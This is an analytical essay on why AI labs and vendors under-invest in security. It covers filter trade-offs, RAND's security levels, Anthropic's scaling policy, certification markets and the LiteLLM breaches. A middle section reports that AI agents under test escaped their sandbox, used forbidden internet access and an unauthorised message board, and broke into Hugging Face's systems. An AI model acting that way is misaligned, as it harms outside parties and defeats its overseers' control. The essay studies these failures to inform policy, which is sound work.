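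Even a filter with a small error rate can disrupt long tasks. If it blocks one harmless action in 1,000, it will interrupt about 4% of 40-action tasks. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's filters against misuse block some harmless requests, and says it chose a wide safety margin while it improves them. When a filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. This happened in 23% of runs on Gray Swan's test, and in about half of the coding runs. Ordinary users probably see it less often, since that test consists of attacks, but a customer who pays for the newest model has reason to resent getting an older one.

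Restricting an agent's permissions limits what it can do for the user. It cannot pay a bill if it cannot open the bank's website, or read private email if it stays logged out. Requests for approval take up attention that the user hoped to save. When Anthropic let its browser agent approve safe actions automatically, users no longer had to approve those actions, but running a classifier added a cost.

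Customers notice these drawbacks at once but may never learn of an attack that a safeguard stopped, so companies have a commercial reason to loosen their controls. Anthropic's filters blocked Fable 5 from looking for vulnerabilities in source code, but the company let Opus 5 do so to help coding customers write more secure programs. That change may improve security overall, and so may Anthropic's exemptions for verified defenders. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that Anthropic also planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier models without telling the user, but gave up the secrecy after two days because of a "massive negative reaction".

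### Schedules and budgets in 2026

The time for testing before release appears to have shrunk. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some outside testers said they had far less time than before to study new models, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often shared a single connection to the model with capped usage, so they could not run large tests in the time they had. They were checking what models can do, such as breaking into computers, rather than how well products resist prompt injection, but both kinds of testing have to fit in before the same launch date.

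Testers were also short of money. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, said the short deadlines and limited access arose because labs let testers in voluntarily. Testers have to "stay on their good side", so it is awkward to demand another month.

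A month's delay matters more when labs release models often. If a lab replaces its best model every four months, roughly the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a month's delay takes away a quarter of the model's time as the lab's best. Investors who doubt that AI spending will pay off are likely to add to the pressure, since delays also postpone revenue. This pressure is a reason to expect tight security budgets, though it does not show that any lab has cut one. Labs have less reason to rush security work that does not delay a product, and security inside the labs has its own incentive problems.

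### Does security sell?

Businesses that would lose a great deal in a breach should be willing to pay for a safer product, which gives vendors that want their business a reason to delay release. Anthropic's handling of its browser agent is consistent with this. The company kept the agent in a pilot, improved its defences and published attack rates, which buyers can also use to judge its security. It also lets administrators at large customers restrict the agent to approved websites.

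A limited release can also be a cheap form of delay. If the email agent in the earlier example were released to only 1% of its expected customers for the first month, and damage were proportional to the number of users, the expected damage would fall from $12 million to $120,000. The company would still learn how people attack the product. It would lose most of the month's sales, but a waiting list might keep some customers from going to a rival.

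Anthropic has also withheld a model from general sale. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards in areas such as biology, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Because the restriction is meant to prevent misuse, it is weak evidence of whether customers pay for their own protection. Anthropic can also still earn some revenue from the model, since Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, a product that looks for flaws in customers' code and is available to every business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan.

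These cases show that a lab can delay or restrict a product and stay in business, but not that better security earned back the cost of the delay, because the company may also have acted out of caution or to protect its reputation. OpenAI launched Atlas while describing the same problem as unsolved, so the prospect of business customers does not always outweigh the advantage of being early.

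## Why do AI companies under-protect their own models and research systems?

Product security mostly delays launches, but securing model weights and research systems mostly slows down research, because strict controls limit who can use a model, what code they can run and where they can work. The slowdown hurts the lab, while much of the damage from a stolen model or an escaped experiment would fall on outsiders. A lab that adopts strict controls when its rivals don't may also fall behind them.

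### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) based its five security levels on published sources and interviews with about 30 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier labs. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system can probably stop, and it requires a minimum set of measures, including all those from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Cost to the lab |
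|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Low; mostly standard commercial products |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | Current best practice, applied everywhere |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Few people with access to weights, interfaces that make copying hard | Researchers lose free access to weights |
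| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence | Much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience; possibly changes to data centres |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, eight independent layers | Years of development, probably with government help |

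RAND's experts largely agreed about security levels 1 and 2 (SL1 and SL2). At the top two levels, they disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, and they varied widely in how much they thought these measures would cost and whether they considered them necessary. Some thought model weights could not be secure unless a lab cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

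They also argued about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights take up terabytes, so a slow enough connection would make them hard to steal, but the connection must still be fast enough to carry the model's answers. Suppose the weights fill 4 terabytes and the lab serves 2 billion answers a day, averaging 2 kilobytes each. The answers also total 4 terabytes a day, so a thief who controlled a single connection just fast enough to carry them could copy the weights in a day. If the lab split the traffic evenly among 100 sites, each with its own limit, copying the weights from one site would take 100 days.

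Research methods are even harder to protect, because people carry them in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. It lists 44 ways for these to leak, including a casual conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The first two levels of the scale add little burden to daily work. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Protecting methods probably hampers research more than locking up a file of weights does, because researchers need to discuss their methods with each other.

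### Where the labs stand

Outsiders have little direct evidence of how secure the labs are. Informal estimates have put most of them at SL2 or SL3, but these are judgements rather than audits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who consulted experts and reviewed published work, think most frontier developers may already use the lower-level measures.

Anthropic's own policy also suggests that the company has not reached SL4. Anthropic says it has had a set of protections called ASL-3 in place since May 2025, but its current policy presents SL4 as something the whole industry should reach and does not commit Anthropic to reaching it alone. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible for anyone.

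### Requirements that take years

To reach SL5 by the end of the decade, a lab would have to start some of the work now. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on that work. It is a first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that has consulted senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The group wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. It is planning for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion for a single operation.

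The draft's main long-term requirements are:

- Buildings that follow US rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence, with shielding against stray electronic signals.
- AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host processor for part of this. Chip designers need years to add such features, so labs have to ask for them early.
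- Five tiers of staff vetting, with two people present for the most sensitive work. Private companies may not be able to vet people well enough without government help.
- A network with no outside connections. Each store of weights stays in one building, and large transfers between buildings travel on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

The isolated network supports training and internal use, but not sales over the internet. RAND thought labs would need more research before they could serve customers at SL5. SL5 therefore suits a lab that earns more by using a model for its own research than by selling access to it. Thiergart and colleagues have this case in mind, since they expect labs to need SL5 as AI research nears automation.

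A lab has to pay for much of the preparation for SL5 before it knows whether it will need SL5. Suppose preparation costs $600 million and there is a 20% chance that the lab will need SL5 in 2029. If it does, being ready will be worth $1 billion to the lab and $9 billion to everyone else. The lab's expected benefit is only $200 million, so it doesn't prepare, even though the total expected benefit, including the lab's, is $2 billion.

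### A game between two labs

Competition gives labs another reason to skimp on security. Suppose two labs each decide whether to secure their weights thoroughly or to skimp and put the money and staff time into research. In each pair of numbers, Lab A's result comes first, and higher is better.

| | Lab B secures | Lab B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A secures** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A skimps** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

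If Lab B secures its weights, Lab A gets a payoff of 4 by skimping on security and 3 by securing its own weights. If Lab B skimps, Lab A gets 2 by skimping and 1 by securing. Lab A therefore does better by skimping whatever Lab B does, and so does Lab B in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both labs skimp and get 2, although each would get 3 if both secured their weights.

A penalty of 1.5 for skimping makes securing the better choice whatever the other lab does. A lab that skimps alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by securing. If both skimp, each gets 0.5, and either could get 1 by securing its weights instead. Any penalty greater than 1 is enough in this game. The penalty could be a fine, lost business or the expected cost of a theft to the lab itself.

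*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition between AI developers can also be a problem of trust. The example becomes one if a lab that skimps while the other secures its weights gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because business partners avoid it, and the other numbers stay the same. Each lab then does best by copying the other, so neither gains by changing course alone, whether both secure their weights or both skimp. Lab A should secure its weights only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that Lab B will too.

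Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to part of this game. A lab is more likely to secure its weights if it is more confident that the other lab will do the same, if it gets more than 3 when both do, or if it loses less by being the only secure lab. It is also more likely to do so if it gains less from skimping alone, or if it gets less than 2 when both skimp.

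Labs have trouble trusting each other because they can't easily inspect each other's security. If two labs have equally capable models, a thief can pick the less secure one, as in the "weakest target" game, so the public may benefit little if only one lab secures its weights.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers a partial test of this explanation, because the company promised strict protections before it knew what its rivals would do. The first version, from September 2023, linked a model's abilities to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in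 detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined.

The promise at first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The second version of the policy allowed it to do so if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

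Shortly before activating ASL-3 for the first time in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security part of that standard in version 2.2 of its policy. The standard no longer covered theft by employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 does cover disloyal employees, and one of its main remedies is to give fewer people access to the weights. That remedy also hampers researchers, so the change is consistent with the idea that labs give up the controls that most interfere with their own work. But Anthropic may instead have thought that defending against such employees belonged at a higher level.

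Version 3.0, released in February 2026, made a much larger change by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund note that SL4, which the old policy treated as a future requirement for Anthropic, now appears only among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause but kept the protections it already had.

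Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet, and it cited RAND's assessment of SL5 as an example. ASL-3, by contrast, had been practical for a company acting alone.

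According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it to adopt expensive protections or pause.

Impossibility is a better explanation for the retreat from SL5 than for the retreat from SL4. RAND described SL4 as costly and disruptive but not as out of reach, although one important SL4 measure, hardware that keeps weights encrypted while the model runs, was not ready for production in 2024. The two-lab game predicts Anthropic's choice to meet the affordable standard alone and make the expensive one depend on others. But a company that only wanted to save money might have made the same choice, and the policy alone cannot rule that out.

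Under its old policy, Anthropic would begin with strong protections and relax them if competitors did not follow. Under the new one, it begins with weaker protections and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If two labs simply copy each other, they keep the level of protection they both started with, even if it is weak. Anthropic has promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's more effective protections when the cost is comparable, so one lab's improvement could still spread.

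Anthropic has replaced its old promises with published security goals, and it grades its own progress toward them. One goal is to fund unusual research into "unprecedented levels" of information security. The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover models it uses only internally if those models pose significant extra risks. Outside experts review the reports only in certain circumstances.

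Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

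Other labs had made similar reservations. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers did the same. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and ensure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

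### OpenAI's decisions around the Hugging Face incident

A lab has to contain its own experiments as well as guard its model weights. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the environment's controls "balanced security and utility" based on the company's understanding of the threat at the time. The rules allowed web access or extra software for experiments that needed them.

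Staff had several chances to stop the tests.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 alert |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
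| July 5 | Another alert revealed that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI fixed the problems it knew of and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A further alert led to a wider investigation | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The main attack began on July 8, one day after the tests resumed. OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

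Incentives may help explain the June decision. Stopping a test causes an immediate and visible delay, while the harm from letting it continue is uncertain and may fall on another company. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also specifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

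OpenAI's customers had better protection than its research systems did. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards during tests to measure its models' full abilities. That is a good reason to remove filters that block hacking, but a weaker reason not to monitor the models' written reasoning, because monitoring need not stop a model from completing the test. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents this way, but not these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

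After the incident, OpenAI accepted research delays that it had previously avoided. It said in July that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". By mid-August it had paused training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Many other experiments could not resume until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI attributed these measures partly to the hacking abilities of its upcoming Astra model, so the incident was not the only cause.

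These delays suggest that skimping on security was against even OpenAI's own interests. Stopping one test in June would probably have set the company back much less. Harm to outsiders gave OpenAI too little reason to be careful, but the company also seems to have underestimated the risk to itself.

### Was this a new kind of failure?

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Satya Thallam (2026) argues that AI labs could have prevented the recent testing failures, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems, by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. In Thallam's view, the test environments were faulty, and the models did not simply outsmart the people in charge. The security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about OpenAI in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He points out that designers of modern isolated environments,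 such as those in web browsers, assume that attackers will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

OpenAI's defence is that its agents combined several flaws that nobody had known about. No company can repair a flaw before someone finds it, but the practice that Horatau describes is meant for this situation, because a second, independent barrier can still work after an unknown flaw defeats the first. OpenAI's remedies include separate layers of network isolation, tighter limits on outgoing connections and more consistent monitoring. These are conventional measures, although reading a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour is newer.

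If Thallam is right, the incident resulted more from a failure to use known precautions than from an unsolved technical problem. That makes incentives a more plausible cause, though not the only plausible one. OpenAI may have been willing to pay for a second barrier but thought the first would be enough.

### Don't labs already want to protect their secrets?

One could object that labs already have a strong reason to guard their frontier models because the models are so valuable. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In the two-lab game, this would mean that a lab's own expected losses from theft already amount to a penalty greater than 1.

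A lab whose model weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it loses money only if the thief uses the stolen one to compete with it or to help a rival. A foreign intelligence service could secretly use a stolen model to break into hospitals or power stations, and the lab might not lose a single customer. RAND likewise distinguishes the commercial motive for security from the public's interest in it.

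The commercial value of a stolen model also falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued and computing prices stayed the same, a rival could match a $200 million model for $100 million after eight months and $50 million after sixteen. The danger to the public doesn't fall in the same way, because the stolen copy keeps all its capabilities.

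A company worried mainly about its business would therefore want to stop criminals, industrial spies and disloyal employees. SL3 covers those attackers, and labs' security seems to be at about that level or slightly below. This match is only rough evidence that business concerns shape labs' security, because the estimates of that security are informal and a state might steal a model to benefit its own companies, which would give a lab a commercial reason to go beyond SL3.

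Labs' own reason to protect their models is likely to grow. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of a frontier model's value to come from the research it does inside the lab, and a competitor that stole such a model could use it to catch up. Labs may then want SL5 for their own sake, but the buildings and chips would still take years to prepare. Wanting to keep secrets also gives a lab little reason to protect outsiders from its experiments. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents copied private data that belonged to someone else.

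## Why do customers seldom see an AI system's security before a breach?

Customers could strengthen vendors' incentives by paying more for products that are harder to attack, but only if they can tell which products those are. A customer who tries out an AI agent can see whether it books the right flight, but not whether a hidden instruction in the airline's email would make it send the user's passport scan to a stranger. Customers therefore rely on certificates, published test results and other signals, many of which an insecure vendor can also obtain.

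### Why secure agents leave the market

George Akerlof won a Nobel prize for explaining how a market for lemons drives out good products. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore retell his example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are worth $2,000, half are "lemons" worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which.

The same thing can happen with AI agents. Suppose 50 vendors sell secure agents, each worth $2,000 a year to a customer, and 50 sell insecure ones, each worth $1,000. A secure agent costs its vendor $1,700 a year per customer, and an insecure one costs $800.

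1. Customers can't tell the agents apart. They have an even chance of getting a secure one, so they will pay at most the average value, $1,500.
2. At that price, a secure vendor loses $200 on every customer, so it leaves the market.
3. Customers realise that only insecure agents remain and will now pay at most $1,000.
4. The insecure vendors still earn $200 per customer, so they stay.

Customers would pay $1,900 for an agent they knew to be secure, leaving its vendor a $200 profit. That sale doesn't happen because the vendor cannot prove that the agent is secure.

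If 80 of the 100 agents were secure, the average value would be $1,800, enough to cover a secure vendor's costs. But a vendor that quietly stopped hardening its agent would save $900 per customer, while the average value would fall by only $10. If every vendor did this, the price would still fall to $1,000.

In practice, secure vendors may stay in the market, because hardening is partly a one-off cost and a vendor that has already paid it can keep selling at a low price. But that vendor has little reason to pay for hardening the next version. Similarly, Anderson and Moore expect a race to the bottom in antivirus software, because users who can't tell good products from bad might as well buy the $10 one as the $20 one.

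### Sellers who don't know either

Ian Grigg argues in *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (Financial Cryptography, 2010) that security vendors are as ill-informed as their customers, whereas Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling. He calls the result a "Market for Silver Bullets". He cites a Forrester survey in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Unlike someone who buys a bad car and soon finds out, these companies apparently hadn't learned much even from their own breaches.

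The survey covered buyers, and Grigg admits that he has only anecdotes about sellers. He suggests questioning both groups and checking whether vendors' claims match their customers' incident rates. He doubts that anyone would pay for such a study, because vendors don't want to measure their own performance and buyers have few powerful, independent institutions to measure it for them.

If Grigg is right, secure vendors don't know that they are secure, so they don't leave the market, and all 100 vendors sell at $1,500. Suppose one of them could spend $200 per customer to raise the chance that its agent is secure from 50% to 90%. That would be worth $400 to each customer, but customers can't see the improvement, so the price stays the same and the vendor doesn't spend the money. Vendors still harden their agents too little, even though none of them is hiding what it knows about security.

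Making vendors reveal what they know helps in Akerlof's market, but in Grigg's the vendors don't know either, so someone has to do the testing first. AI products probably involve both problems. Frontier labs test their models against prompt injection and know more about the results than their customers do, while a small firm that builds an agent on a lab's model may never have run such a test.

### Why a trial tells customers so little

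Ordinary software usually does the same thing each time it receives the same input. An AI agent may ignore a hidden instruction once and follow it the next time, so a customer has to estimate how often it fails. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 test attacks without a failure. A customer would have to run about 770 attacks on that agent, and as many on one that fails 3% of the time, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level.

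The model may also change after the purchase, so a customer who tested an agent in August may be using a different model by October. LiteLLM (2026), whose software connects other programs to AI models, announced on its blog support for 12 new models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 1 September and 17 November 2026. In November it added support for "-latest" names, which let a program move to a vendor's newest model without anyone choosing it.

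Risk also depends on what the customer connects to the agent. An agent that answers questions from a public product manual can leak very little, but it can leak a lot if it also has access to a sales team's mailbox. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model's underlying behaviour. Breeze requires human approval for actions by default, but a business can also have agents run in the background without it. Testing Breeze with approvals switched on therefore gives little information about an agent that runs without them.

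Finally, a test covers only the attacks the testers tried, but a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. A customer who saw good results for Anthropic's browser agent in 2025 could not have predicted how the same safeguards would perform against the stronger attacks of 2026.

### What a certificate covers

Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an independent accountant examines a company's controls in areas such as security, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls at one point in time, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and TechInformed notes that it also requires an independent audit.

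Both concern how a company runs its security, such as who can log in to its servers and whether it checks its suppliers. This matters because an intruder on those servers could read customers' data. But a company can meet all these requirements and still sell an agent that follows hidden instructions in an email.

A certificate helps a customer choose only if insecure vendors are much less likely to have one than secure vendors. Suppose 90% of the secure vendors and 80% of the insecure ones in the lemons example have a SOC 2 report. If a vendor has the report, the chance that its agent is secure rises from 50% to about 53%, so the most a customer should pay rises from $1,500 to about $1,530. If only 10% of the insecure vendors had a report, the chance would rise to 90%, and the customer could pay $1,900.

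The company under audit pays for the report and usually wants it quickly, because large customers won't sign without one, and this favours lenient auditors. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a proper SOC 2 audit used to be slow and expensive because the auditors went through the controls in detail. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, warns directors that low-cost providers are spreading and that some of their reviews may be rubber stamps. The Forrester survey that Grigg discusses found that compliance, rather than security, drove companies' security budgets. A company that budgets this way may buy whatever earns the certificate and leave a more dangerous gap open.

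### Attack rates, outside tests and bounties

Customers can learn much more about an agent from system cards, the documents in which labs describe how they tested a model. Some include how often attacks succeeded, which is close to what a customer wants to know. Publishing these results also carries some risk for the lab, because outsiders can run their own attacks and report higher success rates.

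The rates are hard to compare because, as with the Claude models, they depend heavily on who designed the test. If a customer sees 2% for one vendor's agent and 6% for another's, the difference may come from the tests rather than the agents.

An outside tester who attacks every product the same way avoids this problem, but may depend on vendors for access or have security products to sell. Even a careful comparison becomes outdated when a vendor changes the model.

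Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, can provide evidence of a product's security. Few reports may mean that the product is secure or that nobody looked, so the size of an unclaimed reward is more informative. If a vendor offers $200,000 to anyone who can make its agent leak a user's emails, and skilled people try for a year without success, the attack is probably hard. An unclaimed $500 reward is weak evidence, because anyone who found a serious flaw could sell it for far more.

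Anderson and Moore describe a proposal by the computer scientist Rainer Böhme to turn this kind of evidence into a market price. Traders would buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if nobody finds a flaw in a program by a certain date. If a contract that pays $100 trades at $70, the traders think there is roughly a 70% chance that nobody will find a flaw by then. Customers could compare these prices without understanding the tests, but a contract for an AI agent would have to define a flaw precisely and specify the model version.

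### What the developers of 30 agents disclose

Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. The agents included chat assistants, browser agents and tools that businesses use to build their own agents.

| What the developer makes public | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 | 25 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report flaws | 18 |
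| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Compliance is the most common signal but the least informative about how an agent behaves under attack. In counts of developers that publish safety results, "safety" also covers matters such as help with building weapons, so even fewer developers may publish results on resistance to attackers.

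The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of the 13 most autonomous products, only these four disclosed safety tests of the agent, according to the AI Agent Index website. Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many other developers document the underlying language model but say little or nothing about the agent they built on it. Such documentation leaves out the tools, memory and permissions that an attacker can exploit.

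Business customers, who should have the most bargaining power, get less information than chat users. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each AI agent. They found no public information for 66% of the entries on business tools, 60% on browser agents and 44% on chat assistants. HubSpot names the firm that tried to break into Breeze, its AI agent, but doesn't publish the methods or results. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight categories, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in only one.

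Customers were more likely to find news of a security problem with an AI agent than the developer's own test results. Eight of the agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, but developers had published internal safety results for only five.

Missing information doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests, and some vendors may share results privately with large customers. Staufer and colleagues didn't run their own tests of the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

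Economic theory predicts that vendors would disclose more than they do. Suppose three vendors know that attacks on their agents succeed 1%, 5% and 20% of the time. The vendor with the 1% rate gains by publishing it. Customers then assume that the silent vendors are worse, so the vendor with the 5% rate gains by publishing too, and customers can infer that the third vendor is the worst. This reasoning fails if customers don't think worse of a vendor for staying silent, if they don't trust the numbers, or if vendors haven't measured them. Grigg suggests the third possibility, which would limit what a duty to disclose could achieve.

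### LiteLLM and Delve

In March 2026, many AI developers learned that a certificate had given them little information about LiteLLM's security. LiteLLM's software lets programmers connect to more than 100 AI models through a single interface. It had about 3.5 million downloads in one day at the end of that month, according to TechInformed. The company advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certification, which it had obtained with help from Delve, a start-up that promised to use AI to speed up compliance.

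The attack began with a different product on 19 March, when attackers published malicious versions of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM used Trivy when preparing its releases. The company's founders explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that LiteLLM had not specified which version of Trivy to use, so its systems ran a compromised one. All the steps of the release process shared one environment, and the attackers took the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM that were stored there.

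On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from any computer that installed it. One version ran every time the programming language Python started, whether or not the user opened LiteLLM. A researcher discovered the malware because a bug in it crashed a machine. The public package library blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. The attack did not affect LiteLLM's own cloud service.

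Days before the attack, an anonymous writer who claims to work for one of Delve's customers accused Delve of faking its customers' compliance (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, that the audit firms then signed them, and that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place. The writer also says their employer could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any of the work, and that more than half of those measures never existed.

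If this account is accurate, Delve's customers had reasons not to complain. Delve had cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and promised that the work would take ten hours instead of hundreds. The writer admits that their employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and that the web page helped it close deals. The people misled were the employer's own customers, who had no part in choosing the auditor.

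In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies the accusations and says that it only collects evidence and prepares drafts, while licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It says the board minutes are templates for customers to edit, and that similar wording is normal because companies follow the same standards. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, acknowledged that the company had grown too fast and "fell short" of its own standards. He said it was dropping some audit firms and offering customers free re-audits. He also accused the anonymous writer of stealing data for a smear campaign.

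The allegations remain unproven and concern Delve's methods in general, so they don't establish that LiteLLM's certificates were false or that LiteLLM knew of any problem. A customer reading the certificates in February could not have told whether they were false.

A sound audit might not have stopped the attack. Apostol, in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, points out that such audits alone do not keep out malware that arrives through other companies' software. SOC 2 does include a criterion on managing suppliers, and a careful auditor might have noticed the unprotected publishing credentials. But auditors usually check samples of a company's work, so they might have missed the version setting of the one security tool that let the attack succeed.

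LiteLLM then did much of what a cautious customer would ask for. It replaced the exposed credentials, began separating the steps of its release process, hired outside testers and started a bug bounty. Through the bounty, someone reported a serious flaw in how LiteLLM checked users' keys. The company also switched to Vanta, one of Delve's competitors, for a new certification. On 8 September, LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced a report that an independent auditor had validated.

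Six weeks later, attackers got in again. Wang (2026) recounts in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that someone at LiteLLM had accidentally published a master key in May. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. In October an attacker used the key to gain control of LiteLLM's code, and people downloaded the resulting malicious version about 49,000 times. Within hours the attacker was testing which AI models could be used through stolen Amazon cloud accounts.

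The key was already public when LiteLLM announced its new audit report. The auditor may have done nothing wrong, since a Type 2 report covers a past period and cannot list every mistake. A second signal, digital signatures, failed at the same time. LiteLLM had planned them after March so that users could check that a release came from the company. LiteLLM admits that in October its own release system built, signed and published the malware, so the signature correctly identified the source of unsafe software.

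### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

A weak certificate can mislead customers if insecure companies want it most. The economist Benjamin Edelman tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006) by comparing websites' privacy seals with independent ratings, which flagged sites for practices such as spreading unwanted software or sending spam. About 5.4% of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites.

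Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe checked sites too little. If a seal is easy to get, a dubious site has more reason to apply than a well-known shop that people already trust. But sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

SOC 2 differs from a privacy seal because large customers demand it from good and bad vendors alike. That makes it less likely to attract mainly bad vendors, but also less useful for telling good vendors from bad. Nobody seems to have repeated Edelman's comparison for AI companies. Doing so would require reliable data on how often companies with and without certificates suffer breaches.

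### Do buyers pay for security they can see?

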